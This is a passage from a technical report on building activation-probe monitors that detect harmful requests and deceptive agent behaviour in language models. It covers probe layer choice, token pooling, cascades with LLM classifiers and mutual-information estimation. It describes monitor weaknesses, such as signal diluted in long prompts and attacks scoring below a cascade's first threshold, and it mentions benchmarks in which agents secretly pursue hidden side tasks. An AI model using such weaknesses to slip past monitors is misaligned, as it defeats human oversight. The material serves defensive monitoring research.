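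average over matched pairs of [ −log(1 + e^(−c)) ] − average over mismatched pairs of [ log(1 + e^c) ]

The critic can separate the two kinds of pair only if the summary contains information about the parameter, so the first network learns to keep that information.

This objective is a substitute for mutual information based on a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Chen and colleagues could use it because they only needed to find the most informative summary, without estimating how informative it was, which is hard in high dimensions. If an available summary loses no information, it maximises both measures. Otherwise, the two measures can favour different summaries.

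The learned summaries were tested with an existing inference method on three models with known posteriors, using 10,000 simulations for each. On a grid of 64 interacting magnetic spins, the divergence between the inferred and true posteriors was 0.015 with the learned summary and 0.007 with the known sufficient statistic. On a model of a random process over time, it was 0.009 with the learned summary and 0.004 with summaries chosen by experts. The learned summary did better on a model of two correlated variables, with a divergence of 0.042 against 0.054.

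Chen and colleagues also found that, on the magnetic model, a network trained to predict the posterior mean lost most of the information. This is weaker evidence against the posterior mean than it looks, because in that model the exact posterior mean always rises with the sufficient statistic (the slope is the posterior variance), so each determines the other. Either their network approximated the mean poorly, or the values for different cases were too close together to distinguish.

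### Several methods with one objective

Hoffmann and Onnela showed that several of these methods have the same goal. Mutual information is the prior's entropy H(θ) minus the expected posterior entropy H(θ | T), and H(θ) does not depend on the summary. Maximising mutual information and minimising expected posterior entropy therefore select the same summary. In the example with four draws, the expected entropy falls from 1.36 to 0.87 nats, so the statistic provides 0.49 nats, or about 0.7 bits, of information about θ. As Li and Tang also note, both methods minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the information lost.

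The versions differ in how easy they are to compute. To minimise expected entropy, one trains a network to output a forecast Q of θ from the summary and minimises the average penalty over m simulations:

−(1/m) × Σ log Q(θᵢ | T(xᵢ))

When θ is a class label, this is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. Training a probe with cross-entropy is therefore already information maximisation, so the developer needs no separate step to find an informative score.

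The penalty has parts that training can reduce and a part that it cannot. Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, separate the error due to the summary from the error due to whatever reads it. For a label, their result gives

average cross-entropy = H(Y | X) + [ I(Y; X) − I(Y; T) ] + average KL( P(Y | T) ‖ Q(Y | T) )

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even after observing every activation. The second is the information lost by the summary. The third is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probability from the summary.

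In the earlier example, a summary merges two equally common activation patterns with chances of harm of 0.9 and 0.5. If the monitor forecasts 0.9 for both, its cross-entropy is 1.10 bits. Of this, 0.73 bits would remain even with the best forecast for each pattern, 0.15 come from merging the patterns, and 0.22 come from forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.7, the correct forecast from the merged summary. Correcting the forecast removes the 0.22 bits but not the 0.15.

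Because the second and third terms trade off, training a probe does not always produce the most informative score of its type. A standard linear probe converts its score to a probability with a fixed S-shaped curve. In the earlier Gaussian example where harm doubles the variance, harm is likely at both extremes of the score, but an S-shaped curve can give a high probability at only one of them. When the classes are equally common, the probe reaches its lowest cross-entropy by ignoring the activations, even though any linear score carries about 0.04 bits of information about harm.

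Hoffmann and Onnela tested the objective by training a network with a narrow middle layer. The part before that layer computes the summary, and the part after it forecasts the posterior. They then used the summary in ordinary ABC. The three tasks were a benchmark in which θ and −θ produce the same data, estimating mutation and recombination rates from genetic samples, and estimating how strongly new nodes in a growing tree tend to attach to well-connected ones. The results below, from an earlier version of the paper, *Minimising the Expected Posterior Entropy Yields Optimal Summary Statistics* (2022), are average penalties in nats at the true parameter, and lower is better.

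| Summary | Benchmark | Genetics | Growing trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (draws from the prior) | 1.44 | 4.62 | 0.70 |
| All of the experts' candidates | 1.12 | 3.69 | −0.58 |
| Lowest entropy on the observed data | 1.13 | 3.73 | −0.70 |
| Posterior mean, linear | 1.32 | 3.68 | −0.69 |
| Posterior mean, neural network | 1.43 | 3.60 | −0.70 |
| Lowest expected entropy | 1.05 | 3.60 | −0.73 |

On the benchmark, the summary with the lowest expected entropy scored 1.05, the same as inference from the full data. The neural network that predicted the posterior mean did no better than the prior because it had learned the correct mean, which is always zero. The linear version did better only because noise in its training let some information through. On the other two tasks, the neural posterior mean was about as good as the summary with the lowest expected entropy, so the choice of objective mattered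 much less.

The benchmark also shows why it is useful to separate the summary from the forecast. When Hoffmann and Onnela used their network's own forecasts instead of ABC, the penalty was 1.08 rather than 1.05. The summary was good, but the set of curves they had given the network was too simple to describe the posterior, so its forecasts were slightly wrong. Similarly, a developer whose probe produces a good score but badly calibrated probabilities can refit the probabilities without retraining the probe.

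### Charging for size

None of these objectives penalises the size of the summary. Bansal and colleagues give a simple example in which U is sufficient and V is unrelated to the parameter. The pair (U, V) is then exactly as informative as U, so maximising information gives no reason to drop V.

The information bottleneck, which dates from 1999, adds a price. In the form given by Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning*, it selects the summary that minimises

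I(X; T) − β × I(Y; T)

The first term counts the bits the summary retains about the activations, and the second counts the bits it retains about the property. The constant β sets how many more bits about the activations the summary may retain in exchange for one more bit about the property.

Suppose there are four equally common activation patterns, with chances of harm of 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95. Recording which pattern occurred takes 2 bits and gives 0.622 bits of information about harm. Merging the two low patterns and the two high ones takes 1 bit and gives 0.616. Merging is better than recording all four patterns or recording nothing when β is between about 1.6 and 151. Of these three options, recording all four is best for larger β and recording nothing is best for smaller β.

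The general solution works similarly. It assigns an activation pattern x to a group t with probability

P(t | x) ∝ P(t) × exp[ −β × KL( P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | t) ) ]

so that patterns with similar chances of harm tend to end up together. As β grows, the result approaches the minimal sufficient summary.

Alomrani notes that I(X; T) is generally infinite for continuous activations, which leaves the objective ill-posed. Rounding the summary or adding noise to it makes I(X; T) finite. Bansal and colleagues prove that, under a condition typical noisy simulators meet, some noisy summary loses less information than any deterministic one with the same limit on bits, if that limit is too low to keep everything. In their experiments on four simulators, the ranking of network designs also changed with the limit. A summary can therefore do better in a comparison simply because it was allowed more bits.

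A monitor for a single yes/no property outputs only one number, though, so the number of bits rarely limits it. Overfitting is the bigger concern, and the information bottleneck does not control it. A probe with far too many weights still outputs one number, so I(X; T) can be tiny even when the probe badly overfits. Restricting what the probe reads or penalising large weights addresses overfitting more directly.

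### When the most informative summary is sufficient

Chen and colleagues claim that a summary is sufficient if and only if it maximises mutual information, and that this holds whatever distribution the training parameters come from. Hoffmann and Onnela dispute both parts. They distinguish three kinds of summary:

- A **sufficient** summary has a fixed length and gives the same posterior as the data for every dataset and every prior.
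- A **lossless** summary gives the same posterior as the data for one prior and one sample size.
- An **optimal** summary loses the least within the class the scientist is searching, and it may still lose a lot.

The condition I(Y; T) = I(Y; X) corresponds to their second definition.

Hoffmann and Onnela object that the proof by Chen and colleagues assumes its own conclusion. The disagreement is over one step. Chen and colleagues argue that the maximiser must reach I(θ; X), the most information about θ that any summary can carry, and that θ and X are then independent given the summary. The maximiser does reach I(θ; X) if the search covers every possible function, since copying the data is enough to reach it. But their networks output only twice as many numbers as there are parameters, and nothing guarantees that such a network can reach the maximum.

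Their counterexample to the second part uses 100 draws from a normal distribution. When θ is negative, it controls the variance and the mean is zero. When θ is positive, it controls the mean and the variance is one. The scientist may keep either the sample mean or the logarithm of the sample variance. They estimated the mutual information, in nats, under two priors:

| Prior | Log variance | Mean |
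|---|---|---|
| Centred on θ = −1 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Centred on θ = +1 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The better summary under one prior is nearly or completely useless under the other, so neither can be sufficient.

Chen and colleagues are right if the class contains at least one lossless summary, because the maximiser must then be lossless too. It stays lossless under any new prior that allows only values of θ covered by the training prior, because losslessness depends only on how the data are distributed at each value of θ. If the class contains no lossless summary, Hoffmann and Onnela are right, because the maximiser is then only the best available for the training prior, and a different summary may be best under another. In their example, keeping both the mean and the variance would end the disagreement, because the pair is sufficient.

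Hoffmann and Onnela accept Chen and colleagues' claim only for exponential families, and only if the search includes the sufficient statistics. These conditions do not affect a yes/no label, because r(X) is always lossless for such a label. A developer still needs to know whether the probes being trained can represent r(X) or a reversible function of it.

If they can, training on a balanced set does no damage. Otherwise, the choice of summary can depend on the base rate. Suppose the monitor can use only one of two flags. One marks 40% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, and the other marks all harmful requests and half of the harmless ones.

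| Share of requests that are harmful | Information from the first flag | Information from the second flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 1% | 0.028 bits | 0.010 bits |

A developer who compared these flags on a balanced set would choose the second, even though it would carry about a third as much information as the first in real use. Developers can avoid this by reweighting the cases before comparing summaries. If they expect 1% of requests to be harmful, they can give each harmful case in the balanced set a weight of 0.02 and each harmless case a weight of 1.98.

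## Reducing layers and tokens to one score

Developers rarely search over every possible summary, because they fix most of the compression when they design the probe, before training starts. They choose which layers the probe reads, what it computes from each token's vector, how it pools across tokens, and how it converts the result into a final score.

### Which layer to read

Probes do best on layers much later than the first, even though the first layer has at least as much information about Y as any later one. Each layer's vectors, taken over the whole text, are a function of the previous layer's vectors, so by the data processing inequality information about Y cannot increase with depth. Later layers help because they have already done computation that a linear probe cannot do itself. A probe that reads only one token can also gain information with depth, because each layer adds information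 from earlier tokens to that token's vector.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, probed a version of ChatGPT-4o and got roughly their best results at 75% of the model's depth. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for a truthfulness dataset, with the best single layer 64% to 80% of the way through the model in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, the best layer's error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's.

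*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, found that counting back from the last layer is a more consistent way to choose a layer. In three Qwen3 models with 28 to 64 layers, the median best layer was 7 to 11 layers before the last, or 68% to 89% of the way through. The best layer also varied between datasets, so any such rule is only a starting point.

Testing every layer is safer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 32 layers with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the labelled data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has served as the test. The paper then picks the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. The search takes little compute because the probe's weights are calculated by formula from the class averages. It uses only training data,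 so the choice of layer cannot inflate the final test results.

The choice of layer sometimes hardly matters. *D²-Monitor* (2026) tested four mid-to-late layers of a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of generating them in order. The F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, varied by about half a point across these layers.

Developers also choose what to read within a layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which is what most probes read. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, consistently got better results from attention or MLP outputs than from the residual stream. They used attention outputs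 for biological weapons and MLP outputs for chemical weapons, so developers also need to test this choice.

### Reading several layers

A probe can read several layers at once if the developer joins their vectors end to end. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compared using all layers this way with using only the middle or the last layer, on six models. Using all layers raised AUROC by 0.024 to 0.033 over the better of the two single layers. This probably overstates the gain over the best single layer, which usually lies between the middle and the end.

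*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested probes on different numbers of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, using attempts to extract information about weapons. A probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more. Using more layers adds little computation. A linear probe on 46 layers, with a vector of 4,096 numbers from each, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while an LLM with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

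Reading every layer is a bigger burden during development. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of Gemini, partly so that they could save the activations to disk and quickly try many probe designs. Saving every layer makes the files proportionally larger, and Anthropic's developers instead recompute the activations during training. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reads only every second layer, on the grounds that neighbouring layers encode similar information.

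### Changing the vectors before pooling

Tillman and Mossing tested two ways of making a token's vector more useful to a linear probe. In prompted probing, the monitor appends a question to the text, such as whether the preceding passage contains violence, and the probe reads the last token's vector after the model has processed the question. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder to turn each token's vector into features. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token. They took each feature's maximum over all tokens and trained a linear probe on the roughly 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes.

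They tested both methods on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. When labels were scarce, prompted probing generally worked best. With more labels, the autoencoder probe caught up on most tasks, and both usually beat an ordinary probe on the last token. Combining the two methods brought no substantial further gain.

The appended question adds no information about the passage, but Tillman and Mossing suggest that it leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where the probe can read it. This requires an extra pass through the model, although several questions can share most of that pass if they come after the text. Without labels, a developer can compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". This comparison was a strong baseline, but probes outperformed it given enough examples, especially at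 detecting false answers.

Prompted probes also generalized better to new data. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, the autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary probes that had performed similarly on English, while the prompted probes did at least as well. They recommend prompted probing if there is enough compute for the extra pass, autoencoder features if there isn't but the developer can train the autoencoder, and an ordinary probe otherwise.

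Taking the maximum over tokens helped with autoencoder features but made probes on raw activations worse. An autoencoder feature is zero on most tokens, so one high value is informative. In raw activations, the evidence may lie in a combination of numbers. Suppose harm shows up as a difference between two numbers, and a text contains a harmful token with values (3, 0) and a harmless one with (3, 3). The maximum of each number over the two tokens is (3, 3), the same as in a text with only the harmless token.

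### Why long prompts break simple pooling

The basic pooling rules are to read only the last token, average over tokens, or take the maximum over tokens. Comparisons on short texts have found different rules to be best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got its best results from the last token for environmental content and from the maximum for social and governance content. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which detects hallucinations from learned features, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve model-dataset pairs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes at the last token, then used them to score every token and kept the maximum. This did worse than reading only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC, probably because a direction fitted at one position doesn't necessarily work at others.

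The best choice also depends on the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, learned weights over the last few tokens worked better than the last token alone when there were 10,000 labels, but worse when there were 100.

Length makes the differences much larger. Suppose a probe gives 20 harmful tokens a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The mean is

20 × 5 / 200 = 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens

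20 × 5 / 100,000 = 0.001 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens

A lower threshold for long prompts would not fix this. If each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean of n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The harmful tokens therefore raise the mean by 100/√n standard deviations, which is about 7 in the short prompt and 0.3 in the long one.

A maximum has the opposite problem. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. For a harmless prompt of a million tokens, the chance of a false alarm is

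1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Suppose a monitor flags a prompt when any token's score crosses a threshold, and each token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm. If the scores are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged. Keeping that chance at 1% for a prompt of a million tokens would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 100 million per token. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, which makes the problem less severe, but false alarms still become more likely as prompts get longer.

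Averaging over short stretches before taking the maximum is a compromise. With the same noise, the highest score among 100,000 harmless tokens averages about 4.4. Twenty harmful tokens scoring around 5 would stand out, but twenty scoring around 2 would not, because the highest of them averages only 3.9. Averaging every run of 20 consecutive tokens first reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.22, and the highest harmless average is then typically about 0.9. This makes an average of 2 easy to detect if the harmful tokens are next to each other, but the method can miss them if they are scattered through the text.

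### Formulas for five pooling rules

Kramár and colleagues compared five main rules. Write x_j for the vector of token j, w for a linear probe's weights, and n for the number of tokens. The mean-pooled linear probe is

(1/n) × Σ w·x_j

It makes no difference whether one averages the vectors or the scores. The next rule trains the same probe but, in use, keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight:

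E_j = α (w·x_j) + (1 − α) E_{j−1}, starting from E₀ = 0

This is an exponential moving average, and the final score is the largest E_j. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5. A single token scoring 5 among zeros then gives a final score of 2.5, while ten such tokens in a row give almost 5.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It first passes each vector through a small network to get y_j. Each of its H heads, which are separate weightings with their own learned vectors q_h and v_h, then computes a weighted average, and the probe adds them up:

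Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

The vector q_h sets each token's weight, and v_h sets its score. EleutherAI's *attention probes* also use several heads to avoid a fixed pooling rule.

These averages can still dilute the signal from harmful tokens. Suppose q_h·y_j is 5 for each of 20 harmful tokens and 0 for all others. Each harmful token then gets about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of a harmless one. Together, the 20 harmful tokens have 94% of the weight in a 200-token prompt, but only 3% in a 100,000-token prompt.

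MultiMax avoids dilution by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each head:

Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The fifth rule computes attention-weighted averages inside a sliding window of m tokens and takes the largest. For one head, it is

max_t [ Σ exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j) ]

where both sums run over the m tokens ending at position t. Kramár and colleagues call this a max of rolling means attention probe. They set m to 10 and used ten heads.

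None of these rules requires storing the activations of a long conversation. Even the attention probe needs only two numbers per head, its current average A and the logarithm of the total weight so far. When a token with score v arrives, the update is

A_new = A + β (v − A)

where β is the new token's share of the total weight.

### Results on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their 3,175 training prompts included only 41 multi-turn conversations and no long prompts. The test prompts differed from the training data. To make long prompts, the team combined a short request with code from public repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end, or before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The tests also included multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts designed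 to get around safeguards), and attacks an LLM had rewritten as stories.

The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The last column below is the weighted error on the test data.

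| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average and maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
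| Rolling means attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The probes differ by a few percentage points on short attacks but by far more on long ones. The mean-pooled linear probe and the attention probe missed most long attacks, as dilution would predict. The 20-head MultiMax probe missed none but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. Each head adds its own maximum to the score, and each maximum tends to rise with length. The exact figure is less certain, because results for several MultiMax designs varied widely between starting points. The validation data also contained no long prompts, so using it to choose the threshold and starting point could not guard against these false alarms.

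Recomputing the weighted errors from the individual rates gives the published figures only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, rather than the stated 5. Using a weight of 5 changes some rankings. For example, the linear probe with a moving average then has an error of about 8.5% and the mean-pooled one 12.3%, which reverses their published order. The error rates for each kind of prompt do not depend on the weights.

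Changing the design lowered error far more than choosing a better starting point. Picking the best of 100 starting points on validation data instead of a typical one lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It independently produced variations on MultiMax, and its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, which was not statistically significantly different from the selected probe's.

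Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but multiplied the training cost by 22. The rolling means probe came close to that rate after training only on short prompts, but it missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories.

If the prompts in use resemble the training data, the extra design work may be unnecessary. On a set of academic classification tasks with no shift between training and test data, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, and the rolling means probe had 0.979.

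### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

A monitor that can stop a harmful reply partway needs a score at every token, but the training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one then gives dangerous instructions. Training the monitor to predict the exchange's label at every token would push its score for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

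*Constitutional Classifiers++* handles this in the training objective. It averages the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens to get z_t, and weights the penalty at position t by

exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that the probe already considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can give the shared paragraph a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a high weight, which suits a system where one alarm blocks the rest of the reply. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both was best. In deployment a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

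He and colleagues found that this weighting still relies on a few high-scoring passages, and that technical terms in harmless biology questions could set off the probe. They replaced the weighting with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. On weapons-related test sets, these changes raised the true positive rate at 1% false positives by 35.55% over strong earlier probes for streaming text.

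Averaging eight windows gives limited protection against a single token with an extreme score. The windows overlap, so such a token raises 16 of them at once, enough to fill all eight places in the average. The penalty for uneven scores targets these spikes more directly. The method also brought little benefit on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000.

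### Combining layers and tokens

Pooling by features is another way to use the whole text. Spanioli and David recorded whether each sparse autoencoder feature was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. Of the features their method selected, 61% used one of the two measures that cover the whole text. Small logical rules built from these features were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than a full autoencoder probe when restricted to the last token of one layer. Access to all layers and tokens closed most of that gap.

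Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared more flexible ways of combining both dimensions. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply contained a falsehood the model had reason to recognise. All the probes read six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- Two simple probes, one linear and one with a small network, score the last token at each layer and average the results.
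- A covariance probe joins the six layers, compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers, and uses both their mean over the tokens and their covariance.
- An axial probe is a small transformer, the kind of network LLMs are built from, that combines information first across tokens and then across layers.

As in the earlier Gaussian example where harm doubled the variance, the covariance can reveal a difference that the mean loses.

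The main test was SHADE-Arena, a benchmark where some agents secretly pursue a second task while doing the one the user requested. After each step, the monitor added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It filled in "Yes." and "No." in turn as the model's answer and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two. This form of prompted probing helps cancel differences between conversations that are unrelated to the answer.

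On most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, against 0.89 for the linear probe and 0.94 for the small network. The comparison does not separate the effect of combining layers from that of reading more tokens, because the two simple probes read only the last token. The axial probe for Kimi K3 has about 8.1 million parameters, compared with about 43,000 for the linear one, so it would be risky with only a few hundred examples.

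### Handing uncertain cases to a language model

The final score does not have to decide every case. In a cascade, a cheap classifier settles the easy cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₀, the prompt passes.
- If it is between t₀ and t₁, an LLM decides.
- If it is at or above t₁, the monitor raises an alarm.

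To find good thresholds, they start by sending every validation prompt to the LLM. They then gradually let the probe decide the prompts with its lowest or highest scores instead, at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per LLM call saved. This can even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the LLM is wrong.

A cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the uncertainty is large, and they used the test data to find the best operating points, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

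Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses only one threshold for the probe. Exchanges that score above it go to a fine-tuned LLM, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the LLM's. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the LLM, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that ran an LLM classifier on every exchange.

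The first stage limits what a cascade can catch. If 10% of attacks score below the probe's lower threshold, the whole system can catch at most 90% of them, however accurate the LLM is. Operators therefore set this threshold low and accept many false alarms from the probe. In Anthropic's system, an attack had to score in the top 5.5% of traffic to reach the LLM. If the probe were used alone with the same refusal rate, the attack would have to score in the top 0.05% to be caught, so the best probe for a cascade may not be the best one to use alone.

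## Measuring how much information a summary keeps

To rank candidate summaries by I(Y; T), a developer must first estimate it from a limited number of labelled conversations. General-purpose estimators accept any two variables, but they become unreliable when the variables share a lot of information or have many dimensions. Neither problem arises when the label is yes/no and the summary is a single number, so I(Y; T) is fairly easy to estimate in that case. The information lost is much harder to estimate because it also depends on I(Y; X), and X can contain billions of numbers.

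### General-purpose estimators

Nearest-neighbour estimators measure how strongly cases with the same label cluster together. Ross (2014) designed a version for labels. For each of N cases, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and count the m cases of either label within that distance. If N_y cases share the label, the estimate in nats is

average of [ ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m) ]

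The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so each case contributes about log[(k/m) / (N_y/N)]. This is large when the case's label is much more common among its neighbours than in the whole dataset.

This works well for a single score but badly for raw activations. In the earlier Gaussian example, harm moves the mean by 3 units in 100 dimensions. The squared distance between two cases averages 200 within a class and 209 across classes, with a standard deviation of about 28. Variation unrelated to harm therefore mostly determines which cases are neighbours, even though the best linear score has an AUROC of 0.98. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) put the practical limit of traditional estimators at around ten dimensions in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*.

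Neural estimators replace distances with a critic, the kind of scoring network that Chen and colleagues used to learn summaries. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the best-known one, MINE, which trains the critic's score c to maximise

average of c over matched pairs − log [ average of e^c over mismatched pairs ]

With exact averages, this never exceeds the mutual information, and the best possible critic makes the two equal. With sample averages, it can be far too high, because rare pairs that the sample misses can dominate the second term. Suppose the critic gives 0 to nearly all mismatched pairs and 20 to one in a million. The true second term is about 6.2, but 99% of the time a sample of 10,000 pairs will contain no high-scoring pair, and the term will be estimated as 0.

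Belghazi and colleagues gave a guarantee on how many samples MINE needs. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found a mistake in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded variables to the critic's score c, although the quantity being averaged was e^c. With the mistake corrected, the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the largest score the critic can give. A later estimator, SMILE, caps the scores in the second term, but Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it still greatly overestimated a true value of 8 bits when the sample was large.

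Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE avoid this by comparing each matched pair with the other pairs in a batch of K:

average over i of log [ e^c(yᵢ, tᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^c(yⱼ, tᵢ) ) ]

They are much more stable, but their estimates have an upper limit. The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits, however much information the variables share.

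### Why a guarantee cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size

McAllester and Stratos proved that every estimator has a similar limit if it comes with a guarantee. Suppose a method computes a number B from N samples, and B is at most the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with at least 96% probability,

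B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

Small samples from very different sources can look alike. Suppose 1,000 draws from a source are all different. The source might have 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely values (332 bits of entropy). It might also have only 50 million (25.6 bits), because 1,000 draws from that many values contain no repeat about 99% of the time. A method that reported more than 25.6 bits for such samples would nearly always be wrong about the smaller source. The same limit applies to mutual information, because a discrete variable cannot share more information than it contains, and a continuous variable can be divided into discrete bins.

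Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) stress in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that the number of samples needed to certify information grows exponentially with the amount of information. By the formula above, certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

The theorem limits guarantees, and an estimate without one can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest writing mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimating each from the cross-entropy of a trained model. They tested this on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, with batches of 128, and tuned every method using the true answer. The results are in nats:

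| True value | MINE | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimate cannot exceed ln 128, or about 4.85 nats. The difference-of-entropies estimate does far better, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because each of its two cross-entropies may be too high by an unknown amount.

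### Tests on data with known answers

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information. All seven gave estimates that levelled off when the true value was high, even on Gaussian data. One cause is sample size. If Y records which of n equally likely bins X falls into, the mutual information is log n, and it takes at least n samples to see every bin. Another cause is numerical precision. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have 6.56 nats of mutual information, and single-precision numbers can barely distinguish higher correlations.

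No estimator was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least compute. Estimators built on diffusion models worked best for high values but needed the most samples. Critic-based estimators were about as accurate with 500 samples as with thousands when the true value was low.

Compressing the data first made the estimates much more accurate. When two images shared only their class, which amounts to at most 2.3 nats of information, MINE was off by as much as 0.40 nats on raw handwritten digits, but by at most 0.02 on photographs that a trained network had reduced to 16 numbers. KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, did not finish in time on the raw digits and was almost exact on the 16 numbers. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend compressing the data first. This helps to find out whether two variables are related, but not to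 measure what compression loses, because the estimate then applies only to the compressed data.

Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the reliability of information estimates from high-dimensional data depends more on how many dimensions carry the relationship than on how many the data has. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information through a chosen number of hidden variables. With 10 hidden variables, a contrastive estimator came close to 4 bits from only 256 samples. With 100 or 500, it fell well short even with about 100,000 samples. For a simpler Gaussian model, their formula gives the minimum number of samples needed to detect any shared information as about 550 with 100 hidden variables and about 18,000 with 500.

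Nobody knows the number of hidden variables in real data, so they built checks into the method:

- Stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and report the training estimate from that point.
- Give the critic more internal dimensions until the estimate stops rising.
- Split the data into 2, 3 and up to 10 parts and repeat the estimate on each. If the average changes in a straight line with the number of parts, extrapolate to unlimited data. If it curves, drop the smallest parts, and report failure if no straight stretch remains.

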